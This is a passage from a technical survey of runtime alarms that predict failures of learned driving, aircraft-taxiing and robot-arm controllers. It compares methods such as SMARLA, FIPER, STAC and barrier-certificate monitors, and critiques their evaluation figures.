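The test on planted faults also didn't include safe driving by the faulty networks for comparison. The threshold and the false alarms came from laps driven by the healthy network, while the failures came from the faulty ones. A score that was always high for a faulty network would therefore catch every failure without indicating when one was about to happen. The average map value did catch 100% of these failures in all three windows, and Stocco and colleagues suggest that faulty networks are uncertain all the time. Such a score could help engineers reject a bad network before use, but an alarm on the road has to distinguish dangerous moments from safe ones. A fairer test would compare one network's sensitivity shortly before its failures with its sensitivity at safe moments in the same weather.

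Even an accurate measure of sensitivity would miss stable errors, as boundary distance does. A network that fails to respond to a bend, for example, has low sensitivity to the pixels that show it.

Ensemble spread may already capture some of the same information, since it tends to rise both near decision boundaries and where the steering changes steeply. But the networks' outputs can also differ on an unfamiliar image even where each network's output varies smoothly, and the 2024 comparison doesn't separate these two causes.

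### SMARLA: predicting collisions from action values

On a simulated highway, a controller can instead choose from a short list of actions, so its decision boundaries are well defined. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) monitors a deep Q-network that drives on three lanes. At each step, the network receives the positions and speeds of its own car and nearby cars, then selects one of five actions: move right, move left, accelerate, brake or do nothing. A run ends with a collision or after 30 steps.

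SMARLA uses only the network's estimated values for the five actions. It divides each value by a constant d and rounds up. With d = 0.2, the values 1.13, 0.97, 1.31, 1.25 and 0.62 become 6, 5, 7, 7 and 4. All states that give the same five whole numbers count as one abstract state. This reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 abstract ones.

The monitor then learns which abstract states tend to occur in runs that end in a collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues recorded 4,000 runs, 222 of which ended in a collision. They described each run with a list of 136 zeros and ones showing which abstract states the car had visited. They then trained a random forest on these lists, which is a large set of decision trees whose average output estimates the probability of a collision.

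While the car drives, SMARLA updates the list and the estimate at every step. It also computes a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the trees' outputs. The alarm fires when the upper end of this interval reaches 50%, which is earlier than waiting for the estimate itself to reach 50%. (The interval shows how precisely the trees' average is known, not how likely the forecast is to be right. Adding more trees makes it narrower.)

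In one run, the car changed to the right-hand lane and sped up to overtake, then approached a slower car in its new lane. The estimated probability began to rise at step 12 and passed 50% at step 14. The car kept going and hit the slower one.

| Task | Failures in 1,000 runs | Predicted | False alarms | Average step of alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 59 | 40 | 46 | 4 | 3 |
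| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 | 99 | 11 | 41 | 105 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 132 | 132 | 2 | 21 | 74 |

Highway driving was by far the hardest of the three tasks. SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions, and fewer than half of its alarms were correct, although it raised false alarms in only about 5% of safe runs. Some alarms came a single step before the collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues let every run continue after the alarm, so the test doesn't show how many collisions braking would have prevented.

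Much of this difficulty is not visible in their headline figures. They report a recall of 96.6% on the highway after step 10, but this average weights safe runs and collisions by how common they are. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 94.1% of the runs.

Zolfagharian and colleagues also tried counting how often the car visited each abstract state instead of recording only whether it had. This made the predictions more accurate late in a run, but false alarms rose to 67, and the average alarm came at step 6 instead of step 4, with about four steps left.

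SMARLA doesn't measure boundary distance either, though it has the five values needed to compute the action gap. In the example above, accelerating is worth 1.31 and doing nothing is worth 1.25. If the values were swapped, the car would choose a different action, but SMARLA would assign the same abstract state. Its rounding therefore removes the small differences that decide which side of a boundary the car is on. Zolfagharian and colleagues did not compare SMARLA with an alarm that uses the action gap alone, so the highway test does not show whether the gap would have done better or worse.

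### Newer driving models

DAVE-2, from 2016, only follows a road. Newer driving models also track other road users and the road layout, then plan a path for the next few seconds. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on three of these models, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, in simulated towns. The failures were collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route.

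Their own alarm, SRP, reads the model's internal features for other road users, its own car and the road. It gives each item a risk score and combines the scores with a smoothed maximum, so that one dangerous car isn't lost among many harmless ones. Unlike SelfOracle and the ensembles, SRP needs recorded failures to learn from. A simpler alarm, temporal consistency, measures how much the model's recent plans and commands have changed. It resembles the check for label changes, since a plan that keeps switching suggests the model is close to a boundary between two plans.

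| Driving model | AUROC, SRP | AUROC, temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 |

These figures measure how well an alarm separates the last two seconds before a failure from other moments. With thresholds chosen in advance on separate routes, SRP still gave better warnings on UniAD and VAD, but not on DriveTransformer. On DriveTransformer, temporal consistency caught 60% of the failures with false alarms in 4.3% of safe moments, while SRP caught 44% with false alarms in 5.2%. Alarms that fired in time came on average between 1.1 and 1.5 seconds before the failure.

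Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recordings from real cars but did not run any monitor in a moving car. They first tested alarms on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around the car. They counted an average error of more than half a meter in the lanes it found as a failure. An alarm for unfamiliar internal features had an AUROC of at most 0.729. One trained on past errors to recognize risky features reached 0.780, and one that used only the finished map reached 0.825.

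Advani and colleagues found a similar pattern with VAD, where they counted a planned path as a failure if it was more than 2 meters, on average, from the path the car actually took. An alarm that used the model's internal features had an AUROC of 0.868. One that used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal features did not clearly improve it. The simpler alarm could have an unfair advantage because the planned path helps define this kind of failure. They therefore repeated the test with other failures, such as touching the edge of the road, and again found no clear benefit from the internal features.

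In both the LaneSegNet results and the 2024 comparison, the alarm for unfamiliar inputs did worse than alarms that respond more directly to the model's errors. But neither includes an ensemble, so they don't show whether ensembles would still come first on newer models. Temporal consistency may be more practical for these models because it needs only one copy of the model and no recorded failures.

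## Driving through gaps and taxiing by camera: where the choice changes and where failure begins

A driving model whose plan keeps switching may be far from a crash. The choice boundary is the decision boundary where a controller changes its action, for instance from driving through a gap to stopping in front of it. The failure boundary is where the whole system goes from success to failure, such as the gap width below which the car scrapes its sides. An alarm that measures distance to the choice boundary warns of failure only if the two boundaries are close together.

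Suppose a car can get through gaps wider than 2.5 meters. If its controller stops for any gap narrower than 2.6 meters, being near the decision boundary is a good sign that the gap is tight. If the controller stops only for gaps narrower than 1.5 meters, the car will drive into a 2-meter gap, and the alarm may not fire because the gap is half a meter from the boundary.

### Measuring the two boundaries separately

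In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) looked for both boundaries in seven driving agents in the CARLA simulator. One, the expert, follows hand-written rules and gets exact positions from the simulator. The other six learned to drive from data.

Each test varies one factor and keeps the rest of the scene the same. The main test varies the width of the corridor between two parked cars, using 12 values from 3.64 meters down to zero. Bulat and colleagues count a corridor as passable if it is at least 2.30 meters wide, which is the car's body width of 1.84 meters plus room for the mirrors and some clearance. Four of the widths are below this limit, so the right action in those cases is to stop.

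Every agent made three runs at each gap width. Commitment is the share of runs in which the agent tries to get through, and competence is the share in which it gets through without touching anything. The team fitted an S-shaped curve to each measure and took the width where the curve crosses one half as the boundary. Where the outcome flipped cleanly between two neighboring widths, they used the midpoint.

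| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 runs at blocked widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 |
| BridgeDrive | none, always goes | 2.90 m | 0 |
| SimLingo | none, always goes | 3.38 m | 0 |

(The table leaves out PlanT 2.0, whose three versions stopped in 3, 0 and 0 of their 12 runs.)

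TFv6's estimated boundaries are 2 centimeters apart, but the uncertainty interval for each is about half a meter wide, so the true distance could be much larger.

Competence also depends on commitment by definition, because an agent that stops hasn't passed, so each refusal lowers both curves. The expert stopped at every width up to 3.02 meters, including several passable ones, which is the only reason its competence boundary is at 3.14 meters. It might have fitted through narrower corridors if it had tried. For a cautious agent, these curves show where it stops but not the width at which it would begin to hit things.

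### Agents that drive into gaps they can't pass

BridgeDrive and SimLingo drove ahead even when the parked cars blocked the road completely, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the cars up to 55 meters. On this test they have a failure boundary but no choice boundary, so an alarm based on distance to the choice boundary would have no distance to measure.

HiP-AD has both boundaries, 32 centimeters apart. Suppose an alarm fires when the corridor's width is within 10 centimeters of the choice boundary, which for HiP-AD means between 2.09 and 2.29 meters. At 2.40 meters HiP-AD usually goes ahead and usually doesn't get through cleanly, but the alarm doesn't fire. For TFv6, the same alarm would fire between 2.72 and 2.92 meters, just where clean passes become unreliable. But TFv6 usually stops by itself at narrower widths, so the alarm works best for an agent that has little need of it. (Bulat and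 colleagues recorded the agents' actions and not their internal scores, so this example measures distance in corridor width, not in the agents' inputs.)

CARLA's standard driving score can hide this fault. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. In the blocked corridors, SimLingo had the highest average score, 52.2, because it pushed through and continued along the route. The agents that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6.

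Bulat and colleagues therefore propose decision accuracy, which averages the share of clean passes where passing is possible and the share of stops where it isn't. An agent that always stops scores 0.50. Averaged over the corridor test and two tests with oncoming traffic, the expert scored 0.74, TFv6 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26.

In the traffic tests, the agents had to turn left across a line of oncoming cars. The team measured the gaps between these cars and judged that each agent should wait in 29 situations. The expert waited in 13 of them, TFv6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned agents in none. TFv6 and TF++ had stopped at every blocked corridor, so an agent with a sensible choice boundary for parked cars may not have one for moving cars.

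Failure boundaries also vary between scenes. Between a vending machine and a row of street barriers, SimLingo passed cleanly through gaps as narrow as 2.44 meters, the best result of any agent, but it needed 3.38 meters between the parked cars. An alarm that triggers only below 2.44 meters would miss most of its collisions with the parked cars.

The choice also changed when no danger was nearby, which is the opposite error. TFv6 chose not to pass a vending machine and two waste bins in 20 of 36 runs, including some where they didn't intrude into the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only when they intruded furthest.

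Retraining can remove a choice boundary. The team tested a warehouse robot about half a meter wide, steered by a learned policy called X-Mobility. In the scene with stacked cartons, the original policy stopped in all 15 runs at blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 runs at passable ones. After the team retrained the whole network on demonstrations from two other scenes, the robot passed cleanly in all 35 runs at passable gaps but drove into the cartons in all 15 runs at blocked ones. Despite these collisions, its average decision accuracy over three scenes rose from 0.34 to 0.50.

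Bulat and colleagues caution that all these results come from simulators and that "blocked" is partly a convention. One version of PlanT 2.0 drove through a 2.07-meter "blocked" corridor three times without contact. Three runs per width is also very few, since an agent that stops only 40% of the time would stop in all three runs about one time in 16.

### Mapping where a taxiing aircraft fails

The team measured these boundaries before deployment but did not build an alarm from them. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) uses a failure boundary while the system runs. The work, done at NASA's Ames Research Center, concerns an uncrewed aircraft that follows the center line of a runway. A network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error,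 and a simple hand-written controller turns these two numbers into steering.

Like the network that locates runway points during landing, this network has no clear choice boundary, but the aircraft it steers has a failure boundary. He and Schumann count a run as a failure if the aircraft strays too far from the center line, usually more than 40 feet (12 meters).

One run in the X-Plane flight simulator takes about three minutes. Testing 20 starting offsets with 20 headings each would take 20 hours, and repeating that for 20 times of day would take more than two weeks. The analysis tool, SYSAI, therefore selects its runs one at a time. It fits a statistical model that predicts, from the starting offset and heading, how far the aircraft will stray at worst. It then picks a start near the predicted failure boundary where another run would be most informative, simulates the run and updates the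 model. The resulting map of failures is detailed near the boundary and coarse elsewhere.

The earlier paper *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) reports the results more fully. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did with 40 feet, and all did with 50 feet. Starts to the left of the center line went much better than starts to the right, so distance from the line is a poor measure of danger on its own. Performance was satisfactory only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. The network was trained on images taken at 9 a.m.; earlier images were darker, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway.

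### From the map to a monitor

The onboard monitor, R2U2, reads the aircraft's signals about once a second and checks them against a list of rules. Many of the thresholds in those rules come from SYSAI. The most direct use of the map is a check at the start of the run. Engineers approximate the safe region with a simple shape such as an ellipse, and the monitor checks that the aircraft's starting offset and heading, as measured by the navigation system, lie inside it.

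Another rule uses a map of where dirt on the camera lens is risky. SYSAI simulated a patch of dirt at different positions on the lens and found that most made little difference, but patches near the horizon or close to the front wheel carried a high risk. The monitor compares the position of any dirt with this map, so it doesn't raise an alarm at every speck. For some positions, it switches to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. If neither network is suitable, a fallback takes over, for instance by stopping the aircraft and contacting a remote operator. A further rule limits how often the system can switch, so that it doesn't go rapidly back and forth when conditions are near a threshold.

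Some of the rules look too weak. One raises an alarm if the heading error stays large for more than 10 seconds. An aircraft rolling at 5 meters per second and pointing 10 degrees away from the line moves 8.7 meters sideways in that time, most of the 12 meters allowed. The rule also relies on the network's own estimate of the heading, which may be wrong when the alarm is most needed. Neither paper reports how many failures the monitor catches, how often it raises false alarms or how early it gives warning.

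### Predicting the path instead of measuring the present distance

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, did test an alarm on a similar taxiing task. They let l(x) be the distance from the aircraft to the runway's edge, negative once it has left the runway, and define

V(x) = the smallest value of l during the next 10 seconds if the controller keeps steering.

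The failure boundary is where V(x) = 0. Suppose the runway edges are 10 meters from the center line. One aircraft is 6 meters off the line and will drift out to 8 meters before it turns back, so its present distance to the edge, l, is 4 meters and its smallest future distance, V, is 2. A second aircraft is 3 meters off the line, but its network misidentifies a side marking as the center line and will steer it off the runway. Its l is 7, but its V is negative. An alarm based on l would wrongly rate the second aircraft as safer.

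To compute V, the team recorded the controller's commands at about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover. They combined these with a model of the aircraft's motion and trained a network to satisfy the equation that V obeys. This took about 15 hours, whereas they estimate that simulating a million paths would have taken 70 days. The map showed the mistake with the side marking, which occurred in the morning but not at night, when the marking was too dark to see. An earlier study of the same task, *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), compared such a map with one for perfect vision and found that the vision network caused extra failures mainly near the runway's edges.

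In service, the aircraft's exact position may be unavailable, so Chakraborty and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the camera image alone whether V is negative. They tested it on five runways, two of which were not in its training data, in evening light, which was also new to it. It detected 98.0% of the failure images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly. A stricter threshold raised recall to 99.2% but lowered accuracy to 89.8%. With that threshold, recall on one of the new runways was 99.9% and accuracy was about 71%, so almost all the errors there must have been false alarms, which occurred on more than a quarter of that runway's images.

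Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the map with other alarms. An ensemble of five networks agreed on a wrong position in some dangerous states and disagreed in some safe ones. Even the true error of the position estimate predicted failure poorly, because the controller recovered from some large errors while some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway. This is less favorable to ensembles than the tests with the steering network DAVE-2, but Chakraborty and colleagues show the mismatch on maps and give no recall or precision for the ensemble.

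The paper's own detector made most of its mistakes close to the failure boundary, where two nearly identical images can lead to different outcomes. The aircraft slows by 0.01 meters per second for each image the detector flags. This cut the share of states that lead off the runway from 25.75% to 14.83%. At 25 images per second, a full stop from 5 meters per second takes 20 seconds even if every image is flagged, so harder braking might have prevented more failures.

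### Monitors for barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is another way to track danger without looking at the policy's choices. It is a function B that assigns a nonnegative number to every state. B is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value at the next step is never higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most the value of B at the starting state.

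*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a randomly changing number x that is safe between −1 and 1. In this system, B = x² meets the conditions for a barrier certificate, so if x starts at 0.2, its risk of leaving the safe range is at most 4%.

When B is a neural network trained on data, the third condition may be false from the beginning, or become false when the system changes. Cao and colleagues built a monitor that looks for evidence of this during each run. It keeps a running score M, which starts at 1 and changes at every step:

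Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × [1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)].

The factor λₜ works like a stake on a bet that B will rise. The monitor sets λₜ from recent changes in B, before the next value of B arrives. The stake is zero when B has mostly been falling, and it never exceeds 1/Bₜ, so M can't become negative. The alarm fires when M reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the engineers accept.

With α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If B rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and λ is 20, M grows by a factor of 1.2. Seventeen such gains, with no losses in between, take M from 1 to about 22 and set off the alarm.

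The bound on false alarms follows from the third condition. If B isn't expected to rise, no choice of stakes can make M rise on average. A score that starts at 1, never goes negative and doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the run lasts. An alarm counts as false if the certificate was valid, whether or not the run would have ended safely.

That difference was large in the experiments. In one simulated system, an added disturbance made the certificate invalid, and the alarm fired in 47% of runs, but the system never became unsafe. In another, with a faulty learned certificate, 43% of runs became unsafe; stopping runs at the alarm reduced this to 23%. With a valid certificate and α = 0.05, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state.

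The team also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. They introduced faults such as rotated movement commands or a constant push on the hand. Without intervention, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs with a fault. This fell to 19 when the alarm was set to stop the arm. The alarm fired in 137 of these runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed inside the workspace without intervention. When an alarm preceded an exit, the median lead time was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. The alarm did not fire in any of the 30 runs without a fault.

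Many of the missed exits happened within two seconds, before enough evidence had built up. The limit on the stakes explains part of this. While B only rises, M can't grow faster than B, so if B goes straight from 0.1 to 1, M reaches at most 10. To get earlier alarms on the robot arm, Cao and colleagues used a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10. By their formula, this raises the guaranteed upper limit on the false alarm rate from 10% to about 27%.

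Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check a similar certificate ahead of time. In their simulation of one satellite approaching another, the monitor computes every state the satellite could reach within a set period under any permitted thrust. If any of these states is unsafe, it checks the certificate's conditions along the edge of the region the certificate marks as safe. For one faulty certificate, the monitor found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead, and in 181 of them when it looked 20 seconds ahead. The calculation averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step. Henzinger and colleagues note that a backup controller may still act too late if the system is already near the edge of the region marked as safe.

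### What each alarm has to know beforehand

| Alarm | Needed in advance | Needed while running |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the choice boundary | the policy | the policy's input and scores |
| Corridor width, if used as an alarm | a simulator and many runs | the width of the gap |
| He and Schumann | a simulator and many runs | position, heading, time of day, state of the lens |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | a simulator, the policy and a model of the motion | the camera image |
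| Cao and colleagues | a certificate, here trained on recorded runs | the state of the system |
| Henzinger and colleagues | a certificate, a model of the motion and limits on the commands | the state of the system |

The first alarm is the easiest to compute because it needs only the policy, but where the system fails also depends on the width of the car, the speed of the aircraft and the position of the runway's edge.

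Alarms based on a simulator or a model of the motion include these facts, along with any errors in them. If the simulated tires grip better than the real ones, the mapped failure boundary will be in the wrong place. Engineers also have to repeat the mapping after every retraining, as the warehouse robot shows. Cao and colleagues' monitor needs no model of the motion and can detect that the system has changed, but it needs the state. For the robot arm, that meant 134 numbers from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors.

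## Robot arms with generative policies: telling a choice between good actions from a failure

A robot arm can usually pick up a mug from the left or from the right. Many recent policies learn both ways from human demonstrations and choose between them at random, so their possible actions conflict even when nothing is wrong. An alarm for these policies has to distinguish a harmless choice from the start of a failure.

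### Policies that sample their motions

A generative policy learns a probability distribution over motions and samples one from it. A diffusion policy, one common kind, starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps, guided by the camera images, until they form a motion like those in the demonstrations. Flow matching is a similar technique that usually runs faster. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large policies that also follow written instructions, use diffusion or flow matching.

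Each sample is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot carries out the first few, then takes new images and samples a new chunk.

If half the demonstrators grasped a mug from the left and half from the right, the distribution of grasps has two peaks. A generative policy can pick one of the two grasps, whereas an ordinary network with continuous outputs may aim between them. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) gives other examples of such choices, including which of several objects to pick up first.

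For such a policy, the counterpart of a decision boundary is the set of inputs where two peaks are equally probable. Suppose the gripper hangs above the mug and the policy draws eight samples, four that move it 10 centimetres left and four that move it 10 centimetres right. Disagreement among the samples is at its maximum, yet all eight lead to a good grasp. Once the arm moves slightly left, all eight samples go left. An alarm based on distance to the boundary would therefore fire near the start of most successful runs.

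This tie is no more harmful than the shop's choice between two orders, provided the robot keeps to its choice. If it switched options with every new chunk of actions, it would hover above the mug, much as the vehicle with noisy readings drove straight at the obstacle.

### STAC: comparing each plan with the one before

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built an alarm for this kind of switching. It is called STAC, for statistical temporal action consistency, and is one half of a monitor named Sentinel. If the policy plans h actions and carries out k of them before planning again, two successive plans overlap for h − k actions. STAC draws many samples of each plan and computes a statistical distance D between the two sets of samples over the overlap. Its score is the sum of these distances since the start of the run:

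η = D(plan 1, plan 2) + D(plan 2, plan 3) + …

The alarm fires when η exceeds a threshold, which the team set so that 95% of successful calibration runs stayed below it.

A simple version of D is the change between consecutive plans in the share of samples that go left. At the mug, the share rises from 0.5 to 1 and stays there, so the total after ten plans is 0.5. If all the samples instead switch sides with each new plan, every switch adds 1, and the total after ten plans is 9.

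In the PushT test, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%.) Sample variance did poorly because it was often high in successful runs too. In a second task, two robots closed a box. Alarms for unfamiliar images flagged every successful run with a box of unusual size, while one version of STAC flagged only 7% of them.

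STAC misses failures in which the plans are consistent with one another but all wrong, for instance when the policy confidently puts an object in the wrong place. In tests designed to produce such failures, it caught 44%. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model, which watches a video of the run so far and judges whether the robot is making progress. Together, STAC and the model caught 93%, and the false alarm rate rose by 7%. The model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, so it suits failures that develop slowly. On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. Agia and colleagues describe their system as detecting failures while they happen, not predicting them.

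Römer and colleagues object that STAC typically treats a choice between good actions as uncertainty. When the policy commits to one of them, the distribution changes abruptly, and this harmless change raises the score. The objection is fair, but calibration reduces the problem, because successful calibration runs also contain such commitments and the threshold therefore allows for them. The resulting threshold is higher, which delays the alarm in runs that are going wrong.

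Another weakness of STAC is that it compares distributions, not the actions the robot carries out. If the distribution stayed evenly split between left and right from plan to plan, the score would stay near zero even if the robot drew left, then right, then left again.

### FIPER, step by step

Römer and colleagues propose an alternative called FIPER (failure prediction at runtime). It computes one score from the robot's observations and another from the policy's planned actions.

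The first score measures novelty. FIPER passes the camera images and the robot's own position through the policy's encoder, which turns them into an embedding, a list of features. Two other networks then process this embedding, one with fixed random weights and one trained only on successful runs to reproduce the first one's output. Their outputs nearly match on familiar embeddings and differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the distance between the outputs is the novelty score.

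The second score, action-chunk entropy, measures how scattered the sampled plans are. FIPER draws a batch of chunks. For each future moment, it divides the range of each coordinate into bins, finds the share p of samples in each bin, and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p. It then sums the entropies over all the moments in the chunk.

Entropy handles the mug better than variance does. Here are three sets of eight sampled sideways positions, with entropy in bits.

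| Sampled positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All eight at −10 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Four at −10 cm, four at +10 cm | 100 cm² | 1 |
| Evenly spaced from −10 to +10 cm, each in its own bin | 43 cm² | 3 |

Variance is highest for the clean choice between two grasps, while entropy is highest for the third set, the scattered samples, where the policy seems to have no definite plan. But the clean choice has more entropy than a settled plan, and the entropy grows with the number of good options. Six equally likely sharp peaks would give 2.6 bits, almost as much as the scattered samples.

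FIPER next adds up each score over a window of recent decisions, so that one odd image or a brief choice between good actions has little effect. It compares each sum with a threshold that varies during the run. The thresholds come from 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

The alarm fires only if the summed entropy and the summed novelty both exceed their thresholds. When the arm reaches for a familiar mug, entropy may be high, but novelty is low. If someone changes the tablecloth, novelty may be high, but entropy stays low because the samples still agree. Requiring both probably does more than the entropy formula to prevent false alarms over harmless choices. The rule can still raise a false alarm when the policy has several good options in an unfamiliar scene, and it misses failures in which the samples agree on a wrong action.

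### How well FIPER did

The team tested three simulated tasks (sorting blocks into boxes, stacking three blocks, and PushT) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). To provoke failures, they changed conditions such as the objects' size or starting position. Detection time in the table is the time of the first alarm as a share of the longest possible run, averaged over the failures the detector caught.

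| Detector | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | distance to clusters of familiar embeddings | 61% | 0.09 |
| RND-A | novelty of the planned actions | 62% | 0.34 |
| STAC | change between successive plans | 68% | 0.42 |
| logpZO | how improbable the embedding is | 69% | 0.35 |
| FIPER's novelty score alone | novelty of the embedding | 67% | 0.18 |
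| FIPER's entropy score alone | scatter of the sampled plans | 74% | 0.25 |
| FIPER | both together | 78% | 0.30 |

PCA-kmeans looks fast only because it flagged about three quarters of the successful runs, many of them almost at once.

FIPER caught 91% of the failures, but it also raised an alarm in 35% of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for runs like those used in calibration, but the proof doesn't cover the type of threshold used to get these figures. They chose that type because it gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. With a type that the proof covers, FIPER raised false alarms in only 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of the failures and its average alarm came later, at 0.47 of the maximum run length instead of 0.30.

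They also tried an alarm that fires when either score is too high. Its best version caught 93% of the failures at a detection time of 0.20, but it also raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. That false alarm rate might be acceptable where a failure could injure someone and a pause causes little disruption.

### A clock does almost as well

Failed runs usually last until the time limit, while successful ones stop early, which is why a step counter did so well in the tests of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked how much this difference matters in other teams' tests. They gave a clock, whose score is the number of steps so far, the same calibration and thresholds as FIPER.

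On PushT, where every failed run reached the 38-step limit, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 71% for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. But it fires late, and on a measure that gives less credit for later alarms, it was never significantly better than FIPER and was clearly worse on two tasks.

To remove the advantage of elapsed time, Li and colleagues looked only at runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum length and counted only alarms raised by then. FIPER's balanced accuracy was 53% on PushT, 55% on sorting, 60% on stacking and 67% on the pretzel. Too few chair runs were left to compare. These figures, which are not far above guessing, are a better guide to early warning than the 78% average.

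The same doubt applies to STAC's strong result on PushT, because its running total can only grow as a run gets longer. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that running totals do best on tasks where failed runs last much longer than successful ones. In their comparison on PushT, STAC reached only 71%.

Li and colleagues then ran 816 new episodes with a policy called GR00T. Changing only the rule for when a run ends raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 97%. In a further 1,248 episodes on two tasks, they measured how much camera images help a monitor that already has the time, the robot's state and its actions. The images raised the AUROC by 0.0035, well short of the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain.

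### Learning from successes, and from failures

The logpZO score in the FIPER comparison comes from FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). FAIL-Detect trains a flow network to turn observations from successful demonstrations into noise with a bell-curve distribution. The resulting noise vector tends to be unusually long for unfamiliar observations, and the score is its squared length. Like FIPER, FAIL-Detect compares the score with a threshold that changes over the run.

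logpZO doesn't take the planned actions as input, so a choice between two grasps can't trigger it. But it also can't distinguish an unfamiliar scene that the policy handles well from one it handles badly.

Xu and colleagues compared logpZO with eight other scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. Balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot when using the best score in each setting, so a single score chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Overall, logpZO was the most consistent. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, whereas STAC took 1.45 seconds because it needed 256 samples, and most of STAC's alarms came after an average successful run would have finished.

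On the real robot, some detectors flagged nearly every run with a crumpled towel or a towel of a new color, including the successful runs, when their thresholds were set from ordinary runs. Thresholds set from successful runs with these towels worked better, but no such runs exist when the robot first handles such a towel.

*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that also learns from failures. The team noticed that when the robot was failing, even at quite different tasks, the VLA's internal features moved into the same region, which they call the "failure zone". SAFE feeds the features from the VLA's last layer into a small network that outputs a failure score. Training needs only a success or failure label for each run, not the time when the failure began.

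The table gives average results in simulation on tasks that the detectors had not seen in training.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SAFE, simplest version | 0.78 |
| Distance to features from successful runs minus distance to features from failed runs | 0.74 |
| STAC with a single sample per plan | 0.74 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 0.71 |
| Entropy after grouping ten sampled actions into clusters | 0.69 |

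(The STAC figure leaves out one model, OpenVLA, which plans only one action at a time.)

The entropy in the last row is meant to count distinct options rather than measure how far apart they are, but it did no better than plain variance. A choice between several good clusters of actions also raises it. Drawing ten samples slowed the two timed VLAs by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, while SAFE added less than a millisecond.

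SAFE's lead is modest, and some of it may come from run length. The simplest version adds a positive number to its score at every step, so the score rises as a run goes on. Cutting every run of a task to the length of the shortest stops elapsed time from distinguishing failures from successes within that task. But when Li and colleagues pooled the shortened runs from different tasks, elapsed time alone still reached an AUROC of 0.59.

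### Detectors from 2026

Several newer detectors are designed to avoid false alarms at harmless choices or in harmless new scenes. *RAFAIL* (2026) checks for novelty in the relationships between task-relevant objects instead of in the whole image. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines the novelty of the last layer's features with the consistency of successive plans. It compares only plans the policy has already made, so it needs no extra samples.

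*LM-X* (2026) triggers its alarm only after three sharp rises in uncertainty in a row, so uncertainty that is high but steady doesn't set it off. This avoids false alarms when a robot has a lasting choice between good actions, but it would also miss a failure in which uncertainty was high from the start.

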